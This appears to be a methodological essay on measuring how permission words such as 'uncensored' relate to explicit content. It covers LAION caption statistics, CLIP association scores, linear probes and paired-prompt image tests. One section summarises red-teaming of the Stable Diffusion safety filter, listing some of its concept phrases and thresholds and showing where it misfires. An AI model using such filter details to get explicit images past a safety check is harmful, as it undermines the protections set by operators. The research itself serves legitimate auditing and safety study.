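In 2021, Birhane and colleagues examined LAION-400M, an earlier collection of 413.9 million pairs. They began with a search portal that returned the images closest to a query in CLIP's embedding space. Searches for ordinary words, including "big" and "small", returned pornographic images. These results could have come from CLIP's associations rather than the captions, so the researchers also counted captions.

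They chose the words "desi", which describes people and things from South Asia, "nun" and "Latina". They counted a pair as explicit if its caption or web address contained any of seven terms, including "adult" and "hot". By this test, 34 per cent of the 34,516 pairs with "desi" were explicit, as were 28 per cent of the 37,769 with "Latina" and 16 per cent of the 16,766 with "nun".

These shares can't be converted into PMI, because the researchers gave no base rate for the same test on the whole collection. The test also didn't use the images. If it matched letters and not whole words, "hot" would have caught "photo" and "hotel". Of the 11,782 "desi" pairs that met the test, LAION's image-based label marked only 164 as unsafe and 9,327 as unlikely to be unsafe. Birhane and colleagues took this as a sign that the label was unreliable. The word test may have been unreliable too, and one can't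 tell how much each method contributed to the disagreement without checking the images by eye.

In a 2023 audit, Birhane and colleagues sampled 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en, and ran them through a detector for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. It flagged 0.298 per cent of the LAION-400M sample and 0.344 per cent of the LAION-2B-en sample. Extrapolating from LAION-400M would have given at most 7.1 million such captions in LAION-2B-en, but the direct sample implied at least 7.9 million. If the frequency of "uncensored" varies similarly, its count in one collection will be only a rough guide to its count in another, even when both come from the same archive.

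The same audit compared the hate scores of captions with LAION's safety scores for the images and found a correlation of 0.227, but a correlation coefficient can be low even when two rare things are strongly associated. Among images that LAION's classifier flagged as unsafe, 6.25 per cent had captions with a hate score above 0.5, compared with 0.24 per cent of the other images. Hateful captions were therefore 26 times as common among the flagged images, which is a good reason to use a ratio such as PMI. The hate scores measure misogyny and racism, so this result is not direct evidence about "uncensored".

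*On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the study, also tested models trained on the two collections. Those trained on the larger collection were five times as likely to match Black men's faces with "criminal", and twice as likely to do so for Black women's. More web data evidently doesn't guarantee that a bad association will average out. LAION had also loosened its CLIP threshold for the larger collection, from 0.3 to 0.28, so size may not be the only cause.

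*SoUnD Framework* (2023) examined sexual content around identity words in LAION-400M, using one classifier for caption topics and another for sexual content in images. Sexual topics were prominent for several sexual identities. For "heterosexuality", the most frequent topic was a genre of pornography. The word isn't explicit, but people seldom use it to caption a wedding photo, so the pages that do use it have an outsized influence on what a model learns about it. "Uncensored" may have the same problem, since most harmless pictures are uncensored but people rarely mention this in captions.

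### How CLIP changes the counts

CLIP helped to select the captions in these collections, so the counts may partly reflect its existing associations. Hong and colleagues studied this in CommonPool, a DataComp collection available without CLIP filtering. They took 12.8 million pairs and, as DataComp does, kept the 30 per cent with the highest similarity between image and caption. In a subsample of pictures with one face, those that a classifier labelled male outnumbered those it labelled female by 42 per cent before filtering and 64 per cent afterwards. The filter also favoured stereotypes, passing captions with "queen" more often if they also mentioned women and captions with "technology" more often if they also mentioned men.

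Something similar could happen to "uncensored". If CLIP already places the word near explicit images, an explicit picture captioned "uncensored" will score higher than a wartime letter with the same caption. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 per cent of the images captioned with the word are explicit before filtering, and that the filter keeps 60 per cent of those but 20 per cent of the rest. A quarter of the remaining images would then be explicit. Much of the association in the filtered captions would come from CLIP, and models trained on those captions would learn it.

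Hong and colleagues, however, found that CLIP filtering removed pairs with sexually explicit captions at a higher rate than pairs overall. Of about 400,000 pairs, 4,104 came from websites that a commercial service had put in a category covering pornography, nudity, extremism and violence. Filtering kept 25 per cent of these, compared with 30 per cent of all pairs. Of the 211 with sexually explicit captions, it kept only 11, or 5 per cent. These are small numbers, and DataComp had already removed many explicit pairs at an earlier stage. Still, CLIP filtering could either strengthen or weaken the link between "uncensored" and explicit images. Where the unfiltered pairs are available, the auditor should count before and after filtering.

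### Whether caption counts predict a model's behaviour

A high PMI describes an association in the training data, which a model may not fully learn. Girrbach and colleagues measured gender associations in both training data and models. They ran a person detector on LAION-400M, which produced 276.8 million boxes, each around one detected person. Removing boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high left 199.9 million in 107.5 million images.

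Three models that accept both images and text labelled a sample of 3 million boxes by gender. From these, 100,000 examples were selected, nearly all with the same label from all three models, to train a faster classifier for the full set. The classifier was 97.2 per cent accurate on test images from the same selection, which probably leaves out the hardest cases, and 95 and 90 per cent accurate on two other datasets. A similar process produced labels for perceived race. On the race labels, two human annotators agreed with each other barely more often than with the classifier.

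The researchers then collected every image whose caption contained one of 63 crime-related words, dropped those with unclear or mixed labels, and compared each group's share of the remaining images with its share of the whole collection. Men appeared with crime words 57 per cent more often than expected, people labelled Black 51 per cent more often and people labelled Middle Eastern 206 per cent more often, while people labelled White or East Asian appeared 22 per cent less often. An excess of 206 per cent is a ratio of about 3.1, or a PMI of 1.6 bits. An auditor could use nearly the same method for permission words, with sexual or violent content in place of gender or race. But the method shows only that a word and a kind of image occur together. A crime word may refer to a victim, a police officer or a film title.

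To find out how much of this carries over into models, Girrbach and colleagues compared the share of women in each word's images with the model's bias. To calculate that share, they counted only images that showed women alone or men alone. They measured CLIP's bias with the association score, a standardised difference between the word's mean similarity to images of women and to images of men. For Stable Diffusion, they generated 100 pictures per word with versions 1.1 and 1.4, 742,000 in total, and calculated the share that showed women.

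Their figure of 60 to 70 per cent is $R^2$, the share of the variation between words that a straight line accounts for. It was 0.64 and 0.63 for the two versions of Stable Diffusion. For one CLIP model it was 0.57, 0.64 or 0.71, depending on which photographs represented men and women, and it was highest with photographs from LAION-400M itself. Eleven other CLIP models showed similar trends. This is strong evidence that simple co-occurrence matters, but $R^2$ describes differences across a whole list of words, so it doesn't mean that captions are responsible for 60 to 70 per cent of any one word's effect.

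Those CLIP scores are for 2,261 words that mostly name occupations and social roles. The fit was weaker for the 356-word list, which has more adjectives and is closer to permission words. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that general words like these often appear in captions that have nothing to do with people. Their count leaves out images without people, although those images also affect the word's embedding. For "unfiltered", the count would miss images of cider and coffee.

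A count of explicit images would avoid part of this problem, because images of cider bottles would stay in the total as harmless. It is unknown whether that would bring the fit for adjectives up to the level for occupations. A single count for "uncut" would also average over captions about diamonds and films. The auditor could count common phrases separately where there are enough captions.

Some of the remaining variation may come from indirect co-occurrence. If "unfiltered" often shares a caption with "uncensored", it could acquire some of that word's association even when the images with those captions are harmless. Girrbach and colleagues name this as a likely influence but didn't model it. They also mention the training method, which could change how strongly a model picks up a pattern, but testing that would require retraining CLIP from scratch. Curved fits raised $R^2$ by only one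 to three points, so nonlinearity explains little of the remaining variation.

Measurement could account for more of the unexplained variation. Changing the test photographs alone moved $R^2$ by 14 points. For Stable Diffusion, the researchers also counted captions in LAION-400M, which only approximate those in the parts of LAION-5B that the model trained on. Its text encoder had learned from OpenAI's private collection. Some of the unexplained variation could therefore come from co-occurrence in data that the researchers didn't count.

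### Errors, missing images and closed collections

Classifier errors usually make an association look weaker. Beaumont reports that LAION's safety classifier was 96 per cent accurate on a hand-labelled test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe images. In the invented collection, where 3 per cent of images are explicit, a classifier that caught 96 per cent of explicit images and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of harmless ones would flag 6.8 per cent of all images, and more than half of those would be false alarms. The ratio for "uncensored" would fall from 20 to 8.8, and its PMI from 4.3 to 3.1 bits. The PMI for "unfiltered" would fall from 0.7 to about 0.3 bits, which is easy to mistake for no association. LAION's classifier must have had fewer false alarms than this, because it flagged only 2.9 per cent of the English images.

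Classifier errors can also create a false association if they are more common for some words than others. A classifier that mistakes swimwear for nudity would inflate the count for any word often used with beach photos, perhaps including "unfiltered". To correct for this, the auditor should hand-check a small sample of flagged and unflagged images for each word. LAION's safety score also puts all unsafe content on one scale, so the auditor can't use it to count sexual and violent images separately.

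LAION publishes links rather than images, and links stop working. When Girrbach and colleagues downloaded LAION-400M in September 2022, they recovered 90.7 per cent of the pairs. That is enough for most purposes, but hosts may delete explicit pictures more often than other pictures, and a later download would then underestimate their share of the dataset.

The largest open collection, LAION-5B, also changed. LAION withdrew it on 19 December 2023 after David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 links to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024 (LAION, 2024). Child-protection organisations and Thiel supplied digital fingerprints of known material, so the team could remove 2,236 matching links without opening them.

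Re-LAION-5B comes in two versions, and both lack other pairs that the original contained. One leaves out pairs with a safety score above 0.95, on a scale where 1 is unsafe, if their captions also triggered a keyword filter. This removed about 1.1 per cent of the pairs. Because the removal depended partly on captions, it could distort the counts for particular words. The other version also leaves out everything that scores above 0.45, for a total loss of about 3 per cent. An auditor who labelled its images with the same score and threshold would find no explicit images.

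A different classifier would find some of the explicit images that remain, but the PMI calculated from them could be misleadingly high. Suppose cleaning removed 95 per cent of the explicit images from the invented collection, whatever their captions. "Uncensored" would then appear in 8,600 captions, 600 of them with explicit images. That is 7 per cent, against a new base rate of 0.15 per cent, so the ratio would rise from 20 to 45 even though the collection would contain only a twentieth as many explicit images with "uncensored" in their captions. To explain a model trained on the original LAION-5B, the auditor would need counts from the original.

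For many models, outsiders can't count the words in the training captions. OpenAI never released the 400 million image-text pairs it used to train CLIP, and Birhane and colleagues note that the papers on Google's Imagen and Parti omit important details about their training data. Outsiders can count words in an open collection instead, but the results may not apply to the closed model. Developers of closed models could publish counts for a list of words without releasing any images.

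A model provides some indirect evidence about the closed collection it was trained on. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers generated an image to match a prompt, such as "A beautiful landscape", and then looked for the words closest to that image in CLIP's embedding space. The closest 20 included several sexual or offensive words, which the researchers took as a sign of explicit material in the training data. But the 20 came from a list of 11,913 words, about a sixth of which were from lists of profanity and body parts, so 20 words picked at random would include about three from those lists.

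## Measuring the association inside the text encoder

Caption counts measure the association in the training data, but the model may have learned a stronger or weaker one. An auditor who has the text encoder can measure the association it learned by comparing the embedding of "uncensored" with the embeddings of explicit and neutral images. This works even for CLIP, whose training captions OpenAI never released.

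### A safety filter that uses "uncensored"

The most direct evidence about permission words comes from the safety filter that accompanied Stable Diffusion in 2022. The filter passes each finished picture through CLIP's image encoder and computes the result's cosine similarity to 17 fixed text embeddings. Each embedding has its own threshold, and the filter blacks out the picture if any similarity exceeds its threshold. The developers published the embeddings but not the phrases behind them. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) later identified the phrases, which include "uncensored" (threshold 0.19), "explicit content" (0.19) and "18+" (0.21). Most of the others name nudity, sex or parts of the body, and none covers violence.

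The designers evidently expected CLIP to place "uncensored" and "18+" near sexual pictures, and they gave "uncensored" the same threshold as "nude". But a chosen threshold doesn't measure how strong the association is. There seem to be no published figures on how many sexual pictures "uncensored" would catch by itself. Most such pictures probably exceed several of the 17 thresholds, so the filter might work equally well without the word.

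The filter also blocks some pictures that aren't explicit. When Rando and colleagues generated 15 pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked eight of them. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". The blocked pictures in the paper all exceeded the threshold for "nsfw", and some were also close to "uncensored" and "18+".

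CLIP can therefore place a harmless picture near a permission word, apparently because of who is in it. The sample is only fifteen pictures, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the blocked share is wide, from 27 to 79 per cent. The researchers also don't say how many pictures they made for the other names. Still, a few pictures are not enough to establish where "uncensored" lies in CLIP's embedding space. An auditor needs to average over many pictures and compare the result with other words' scores.

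### From word lists to an association score

The usual method began with words alone. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, adapted a psychological test that measures how quickly people pair concepts such as flowers and pleasantness. They replaced reaction times with cosine similarities between word embeddings. For a word $w$ and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$, the association is

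$$s(w,A,B)=\underset{a\in A}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(w,a)-\underset{b\in B}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(w,b)$$

If $A$ contains pleasant words such as "peace" and $B$ unpleasant ones such as "filth", a positive value means that $w$ is closer to the pleasant words. To compare two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$, the researchers divided the difference between their mean associations by the standard deviation across all the target words:

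$$\frac{\text{mean}_{x\in X}\,s(x,A,B)-\text{mean}_{y\in Y}\,s(y,A,B)}{\text{std-dev}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

This is the effect size of the embedding association test. With 25 flower names and 25 insect names, it was 1.50 in embeddings trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The researchers estimated that the probability of getting a difference this large by randomly dividing the same 50 words into two groups was below one in ten million.

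To score each permission word separately, an auditor can use the single-word version of the test by Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, which divides $s(w,A,B)$ by the standard deviation of the word's similarities to the attribute words. When they applied it to the embeddings of 50 occupation names, the scores had a 0.90 correlation with official statistics on the percentage of women in each occupation. An association in an embedding can therefore reflect a fact about the world, so a high score for "uncensored" wouldn't prove that the model had learned something false.

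CLIP puts text and images in the same space, so images can take the place of the attribute words. Let $A$ be a set of explicit images and $B$ a set of neutral ones. The association score is then

$$d(w)=\frac{\text{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\text{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)}{\sigma_w}$$

where $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of the word's similarities within each set, averaged over the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "uncensored" has a mean similarity of 0.24 to the explicit images and 0.19 to the neutral ones, and that the standard deviation is 0.025. Then $d=(0.24-0.19)/0.025=2.0$. If the similarities follow bell curves, a random explicit image will be closer to the word than a random neutral image 92 per cent of the time. For a $d$ of 0.8 the figure is 71 per cent, and for 0.2 it is 56 per cent.

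The published tests calculate the standard deviation over both sets together. That figure includes the gap between the sets, so it grows with the gap, and the score can't exceed 2. For sets of equal size, the capped score is

$$d_{\text{capped}}=\frac{d}{\sqrt{1+d^2/4}}$$

and the 2.0 in the example becomes 1.41. Small scores hardly change, but an auditor who compares a large score with published ones has to convert it first.

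Another mistake is to use the two-group formula with only one word in each group, such as "uncensored" against "unpainted". *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) shows that the result is then always 2 or −2, because two numbers always differ by twice their standard deviation.

The auditor calculates $d$ twice for each word, once with sexual images as set $A$ and once with violent ones, and repeats this for the control words. A score of 0.4 for "unfiltered" would conventionally count as a small to medium effect. But if "brash" also scored 0.4, the association for "unfiltered" would be no stronger than for any provocative adjective. If a positive control such as "nude" scored near zero with the sexual images, something would be wrong with the images or the code.

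### Intervals and chance

The images are a sample, and another sample would give a different $d$. Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias*, describe a way to estimate this uncertainty, called the bootstrap. From a set of 200 explicit images, a program draws 200 at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same with the neutral images and recalculates $d$. After 1,000 repetitions, the range containing the middle 95 per cent of the $d$ values is the confidence interval.

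For the invented example, the interval would be about 1.8 to 2.2 with 200 images in each set, and about 1.2 to 2.8 with 20 in each. The images also have to be independent. Twenty photographs of the same two people give the auditor little more information than two photographs would, so in that case the program should sample people rather than individual photographs.

Konavoor and colleagues also estimate how large a score would arise by chance alone. They pool the images, then repeatedly split them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculate the score. With 200 images in each set, 95 per cent of these shuffled scores would fall between about -0.2 and 0.2. With 20 in each, the range widens to about -0.64 to 0.64, and about one shuffle in eight would reach a "medium" effect of 0.5 in either direction. A large effect size therefore doesn't guarantee statistical significance,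 as *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) notes.

Only the method is worth borrowing from Konavoor and colleagues, because five of their six average scores for categories of work fall outside the confidence intervals reported for them. There must be an error in the calculation or the table.

An audit of 20 words with two sets of images produces 40 scores, and at the usual 5 per cent significance level about two of them would look significant by chance. The auditor can use a stricter level or choose in advance the few comparisons that will count.

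### Sexual associations that researchers have found in CLIP

*Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification* (2022) is the published use of the test that comes closest to an audit of permission words. Wolfe, Yang and colleagues tested nine CLIP models, eight that OpenAI had trained on its private collection and an open copy trained on LAION-400M.

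One experiment used photographs of people at work, 20 of women and 20 of men for each of three fields, excluding suggestive pictures and famous people. The researchers compared each photograph with six phrases that describe a person as a sexual or romantic partner, such as "person to kiss", and six job titles, such as "physicist". They put each phrase and job title into five templates, including the bare phrase and "a picture of a ...", which made 30 prompts of each kind. A positive score means that the women's photographs were closer to the sexual or romantic phrases, relative to the job titles, than the men's were.

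| Field | Models with a significant score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 8 of 9 | 1.20 |
| Medicine | 7 of 9 | 1.11 |
| Science | 3 of 9 | 0.65 |

The maximum score is 2, so several of these are large. But the scores compare differences, so a positive score could arise because the women's photographs were close to the sexual phrases or because the men's were close to the job titles. For the same reason, an auditor of permission words should report both mean similarities along with $d$.

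The other experiment used photographs made for psychologists, in which the same ten women show the same emotions once in a shirt and once in a bra. The two lists of phrases were identical except for one word, for example "angry person" and "person". In seven of the nine models, "angry" was significantly more associated with the clothed pictures, with scores of up to 1.37. Sadness gave a similar result in about half the models, while happiness mostly did not. The set contains only white women and has no male counterpart, so it can't show how far the result extends to other people.

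The second experiment is a good model for an audit because both the images and the texts differ in just one respect. It also shows that generalising from one encoder to another is unreliable. For strongly expressed anger, CLIP's ViT-B/16 model scored 1.26 and its ViT-L/14 model scored 0.26, although both were trained on the same data. Early versions of Stable Diffusion used the text encoder from ViT-L/14, so an auditor who measured the smaller ViT-B/16 for convenience could get a very different answer.

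Wolfe and colleagues show that the test can detect sexual associations in CLIP when neither the pictures nor the job titles are sexual. But half of their phrases named sex or intimacy, which permission words don't. People's names don't either. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* reports which words are closest to celebrities' names in CLIP's embedding space. For one actress, "sexy" was the fourth-closest word and "nsfw" the thirty-second, and many cruder words were among the closest hundred.

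Such lists are hard to interpret without a comparison. Fillers such as "oh", "yea" and "eh" appear near the names of both men and women, so some words are probably close to almost everything. "Sexy" and "xxx" also appear on the list for a male actor. An auditor who finds "uncensored" near a sexual word should check whether "unpainted" is just as near to that word.

The same researchers also had a program generate pictures to match each name, as they did for "A beautiful landscape". They made 100 pictures per name with each of three CLIP models of the same design, and counted how many Stable Diffusion's safety filter flagged. The averages for the five women and four men on their list were:

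| Training data | Flagged per 100, women | Flagged per 100, men |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's private collection | 66.2 | 14.0 |
| LAION-400M | 36.8 | 11.0 |
| LAION-2B | 17.2 | 10.5 |

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the filter is itself a CLIP model with 17 phrases. The program built the pictures to match a CLIP embedding, so a name close to "nsfw" could trigger the filter whatever the picture showed. The swimsuit pictures show that a famous name can do this. OpenAI trained the filter's encoder and the model with the highest counts on the same private collection, which may partly explain the difference between the rows. A classifier unrelated to CLIP, or people looking at a sample, would have settled the matter.

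### How training data affects the strength of associations

The differences between the three models raise the question of what makes an association strong. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) ran 26 association tests on each of 131 CLIP models, producing 3,406 results. The models came from 26 training datasets and 55 architectures and had between 102 million and 5 billion parameters. The tests covered every combination of text and images and measured how strongly each model linked flowers, insects, musical instruments, weapons and groups of people to pleasantness.

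The researchers fitted a regression that predicted $d$ from the training data, architecture, model size and dataset size. Only the choice of dataset had a significant effect. The baseline was CC12M, whose makers had replaced people's names with a general word. Compared with models trained on CC12M, those trained on OpenAI's collection scored 0.35 higher on average, those trained on LAION's 0.33 higher, and those trained on data chosen by a filtering network 0.61 higher. The last result fits the earlier evidence that CLIP filtering can strengthen stereotypes in the data it selects.

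This supports the idea that "uncensored" acquires its association from captions, as does Girrbach and colleagues' finding that co-occurrence predicts most of the variation in gender bias. It is also compatible with the large differences Wolfe and colleagues found between models trained on the same data, because an architecture may have no consistent effect across thousands of results and still substantially change the score for one association.

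Ghate and colleagues also compared the scores with the models' performance on 35 tasks, mainly recognising and finding images. Models that performed better linked flowers (correlations of 0.44 to 0.69) and instruments (0.71 to 0.82) more strongly to pleasantness. Most of the correlations for race and age were not significant. Two of the gender correlations were negative (-0.51 and -0.27), which means better models linked men more strongly to pleasantness, relative to women.

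The flower results suggest that a model that learns more from its captions also learns their associations more thoroughly. If "uncensored" behaves the same way, its score will rise as encoders improve. The score might not rise, though, because better encoders may also be better at distinguishing an uncensored letter from an uncensored photo set. None of the tests measured sexual or violent content, so the question is open.

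### What can distort the score

The wording around the test word is one source of error. *Evaluating CLIP* (2021) used CLIP to classify 10,000 photographs of faces and found that the results could change with the choice of categories and their wording. The usual templates, such as "a photo of a ...", need a noun, but most permission words are adjectives. If the auditor adds a noun, as in "an uncensored photo", the noun's own associations affect the score. The auditor can correct for this by subtracting the score of the same phrase without the adjective.

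A single noun isn't enough either. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) describes a version of the test for encoders in which a word's embedding depends on its context. It calculates the effect size in many contexts and combines the results. For permission words, the spread across contexts is as informative as the average. If "uncensored" raised the score of "photo" but not of "railway timetable", the encoder would be using the noun to determine which sense of "uncensored" applies. An equal increase for both would mean the association didn't depend on the noun.

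The choice of images can create a false association. If the explicit images all show people and half of the neutral ones show landscapes, the word "portrait" will get a high score. The neutral set should therefore show clothed people in similar poses, rooms and lighting, and the neutral set for violent images should show similar scenes without injuries. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* shows that an auditor can choose attribute sets to produce a desired result, so the auditor should finalize the images before scoring any permission word.

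Changing the test material can have a modest effect when there are many tests. When Ghate and colleagues replaced the original words and images for pleasantness with ones that people had rated, the share of scores of at least 0.2 rose only from 67.9 to 70.2 per cent. But the variance of the scores from the word-only tests fell by about a third. An audit of a few words is closer to a single test than to their average over 26 tests, so it should use at least two independent sets of images.

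Cosine similarities between two texts can't be compared directly with those between a text and an image. When Rando and colleagues guessed one of the filter's phrases almost correctly, the embedding of their guess had a similarity of 0.93 to 0.95 with that of the real phrase. Between a picture and a phrase, the filter counts 0.19 as a match. CLIP places text and images in separate regions of its embedding space, so even a good caption is far from its picture. A similarity of 0.24 between "uncensored" and an explicit image may therefore be high, while 0.60 between "uncensored" and "nude" may be ordinary for two English words. The score $d$ avoids this problem as long as both of its averages compare text with images.

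A word-only test can even give the opposite result from a test with images. In *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024) ran matching tests on CLIP's text and image embeddings. The link between gender and science was large, negative and significant in the text, but small, positive and not significant in the images. Ghate and colleagues found that pleasantness was linked with older people in images but with younger people in text. They suspect that the names representing older people in the text were too rare for the models to learn well.

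Rarity can also distort measurements of permission words. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had to drop some names from their tests because they were too uncommon in the training text. If a word is rare in an encoder's training data, its embedding may reflect its spelling or the fragments it splits into, which could affect "18+". Comparing permission words with neutral adjectives of similar frequency shows how much rarity contributes. Tone needs a control too, since Dinkar and colleagues found that it had an effect even in a generator trained only on images marked safe for work.

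Some models process an image and a caption together and output the probability that the two match, rather than producing a separate embedding for each. For these models, *Multi-Modal Bias* (Janghorbani and de Melo, 2023) replaces the cosine in the formula with that probability.

According to *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024), even a careful test can confirm that a model contains a stereotype but can't prove that the stereotype is absent. A score near zero for "unfiltered" may mean that the encoder doesn't associate the word with explicit content, that the association appears only in some contexts, or that it lies in a part of the embedding the images didn't reveal.

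CLIP compares a prompt with images using a single summary embedding, which it takes from the marker at the end of the prompt and converts to the shared space. Stable Diffusion's generator receives the embeddings of all the tokens, before that conversion. The two are closely related, but $d$ doesn't measure exactly what the generator receives.

### Encoders that have never processed an image

T5 and text-only language models share no embedding space with an image encoder, so the auditor can't compare "uncensored" with pictures. The simplest substitute is the original test, which compares text with text. Set $A$ contains plain descriptions of explicit scenes, and set $B$ describes similar scenes that aren't explicit. Neither set may include a permission word.

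A language model has dozens of layers, and an association may be strong in one and weak in another. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024) measures the effect size for single words at every layer of BERT, an older text-only model from Google, and reports the average. For an image model, an average over all layers is less useful than the scores at the layers the generator uses. The generator in Microsoft's Lens, for example, uses four.

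A linear probe goes further. It is a simple classifier that tries to predict a property of a text from its embedding. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues did something similar when they predicted the share of women in an occupation from the embedding of its name, though they compressed each embedding to one association score first. A probe uses all the numbers in the embedding and learns how much weight to give each of them. For an embedding $h$, it estimates

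$$P(\text{explicit}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta\cdot h+b)}}$$

where training sets the weights $\beta$ and the constant $b$. The auditor trains it on descriptions of explicit and harmless scenes, again without permission words, and checks it on descriptions of kinds of scene that it hasn't encountered. Sexual and violent content each need a separate probe.

The auditor then applies the probe to a harmless prompt $c$ and to the same prompt with a permission word, $c'$. Suppose it gives "a photo of a street" a probability of 0.02 and "an uncensored photo of a street" a probability of 0.35 (both invented). On the scale of log-odds, which is $\log[P/(1-P)]$, the values are -3.89 and -0.62. The constant cancels in the difference:

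$$\beta\cdot[h(c')-h(c)]=3.27$$

The change in log-odds measures how far the word moved the embedding in the direction that separates explicit descriptions from harmless ones. The auditor compares this change with those from "unpainted", "brash" and "nude", much as with $d$. Log-odds are a better measure than probabilities, which hardly change near 0 and 1 even when the embedding moves a long way.

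Where the auditor should take $h$ depends on the text encoder. In T5, each token can draw on the words before and after it, so the embedding at "unfiltered" can reflect "cider". In most language models, a token can draw only on the words before it, so the auditor has to take the embedding at the end of the prompt or at the fixed tokens that follow it. Since the generator receives many tokens, it makes sense to apply the probe to each one separately. The same procedure works for CLIP's token embeddings, which $d$ doesn't measure.

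If an embedding has 4,096 numbers and there are fewer than 4,096 training texts, a linear probe can nearly always separate the texts perfectly, even when the labels are random. The auditor should therefore judge the probe only by its accuracy on new texts. The auditor should also train a second probe on shuffled labels, which ought to do no better than guessing on new texts.

The probe may also learn the wrong property. Explicit descriptions often resemble text from adult websites, so the probe might respond to that style. In a chat model, it might respond to whether the model learned to refuse a request, since explicit descriptions are among the requests it refuses. "Uncensored" might then score highly because people use it to describe chatbots without restrictions, even if the model doesn't associate it with explicit pictures. It would help to separate these possibilities if the training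 set also included harmless texts in the style of an adult website and refused requests unrelated to sex or violence, such as a request for pirated software.

A high score on a well-controlled probe shows that the embedding contains information about explicitness and that a permission word changes that information. It doesn't show whether the encoder learned the word's meaning or only which words tend to appear with it, although the opposites on the word list help to distinguish these possibilities.

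A probe also doesn't show that anything later in the system uses the information. Sammani and colleagues found that CLIP's text encoder represents negation, yet negation has little effect on how CLIP matches captions to images. A generator might likewise not use the direction that a probe finds, or it might use a feature of the embedding that no linear probe can detect. To find out, the auditor has to generate pictures with and without the word.

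## Testing whether one word changes the pictures

An encoder can place "uncensored" near explicit images without visibly changing the finished pictures. Microsoft removed explicit images before it trained the generator in Lens, so that generator may be unable to draw much nudity, whatever embedding it receives. The rest of the prompt can also outweigh a single word, and a rewriter may drop the word. A low score in the encoder doesn't rule out an effect either, because the generator can learn associations of its own, and guidance multiplies a word's effect at every step.

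The paired-prompt test directly measures how a word changes the pictures. An auditor generates one picture from a harmless prompt and another from the same prompt with the test word added, using the same random seed. The auditor then repeats this for many prompts and seeds. Gautam and colleagues used this design to study negation, but nobody seems to have applied it to permission words.

### Setting up the pairs

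The base prompts should describe ordinary scenes, such as "a photo of a violinist on a stage" or "a photo of a bowl of soup". Some should include people and others should not, since a word might lead to nudity only when the prompt already mentions a person. Any people should be fictional adults, because some pictures of children and of real people are illegal to create.

The test word should go in the same place in every prompt, such as before "photo" in "an uncensored photo of a violinist on a stage". In CLIP and most language models, a word near the start of the prompt can change more embeddings than a word at the end. "18+" doesn't fit naturally before "photo". If the auditor puts it at the end, the neutral comparison words have to go there too.

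With the same seed, both pictures start from the same noise. If the guidance strength, number of steps, picture size and model version are also the same, the added word accounts for the difference between the pictures. But any added word changes a picture somewhat, so the auditor also runs each prompt with the neutral adjectives from the word list.

In a chat system, the auditor should run the test with and without the rewriter, if the developer allows it. The auditor should also save every rewritten prompt and count refusals and blocked pictures separately.

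Each picture gets one score for sexual content and another for violence. The auditor should choose the prompts, seeds and score thresholds before looking at any results.

### A worked example

Suppose an auditor tests "uncensored" with 1,000 pairs, and a detector flags 62 of the pictures made with the word as sexual and 8 of those made without it. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Flagged without the word | Not flagged without the word | Total |
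|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged with the word | 4 | 58 | 62 |
| Not flagged with the word | 4 | 934 | 938 |
| Total | 8 | 992 | 1,000 |

The flagged share rises from 0.8 to 6.2 per cent, a difference of 5.4 percentage points. All of it comes from pairs in which the detector flagged only one of the two pictures, since $(58-4)/1{,}000=0.054$. If the word had no effect, either picture in such a pair would be equally likely to be the flagged one, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 58 to 4 would be about one in four trillion. This calculation is called McNemar's test.

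With $n$ pairs, $b$ of them flagged only with the word and $c$ only without it, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Here the standard error is 0.77 points, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3.9 to 6.9 points. Treating the pictures as two unrelated sets of 1,000 would raise the standard error only slightly, to 0.81 points. Pairing helps little because so few seeds produced a flagged picture both times. Some commercial services don't let users set the seed, so an auditor can't pair the pictures, but this would lose little precision when explicit pictures are this rare.

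Both calculations assume that the 1,000 pairs are independent, which they wouldn't be if they came from 50 prompts with 20 seeds each. All 58 pairs in which only the picture made with the word was flagged could then come from three portrait prompts. The test would show that "uncensored" affects those three prompts, but it would give little evidence about others. Extra seeds make the estimate for each prompt more precise but don't make the set of prompts more varied.

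A standard correction multiplies the variance by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of seeds per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same prompt. With 20 seeds and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 4.8, so the 1,000 pairs are equivalent to about 208 independent ones. The interval widens to 2.1 to 8.7 points. With 500 prompts and two seeds each, the same number of pictures would give an interval of 3.7 to 7.1 points, so adding prompts is better than adding seeds. The auditor can calculate the interval with the bootstrap, resampling whole prompts with all their seeds. Each prompt should also have its own seeds, in case a particular seed tends to produce a large figure in the centre of the picture.

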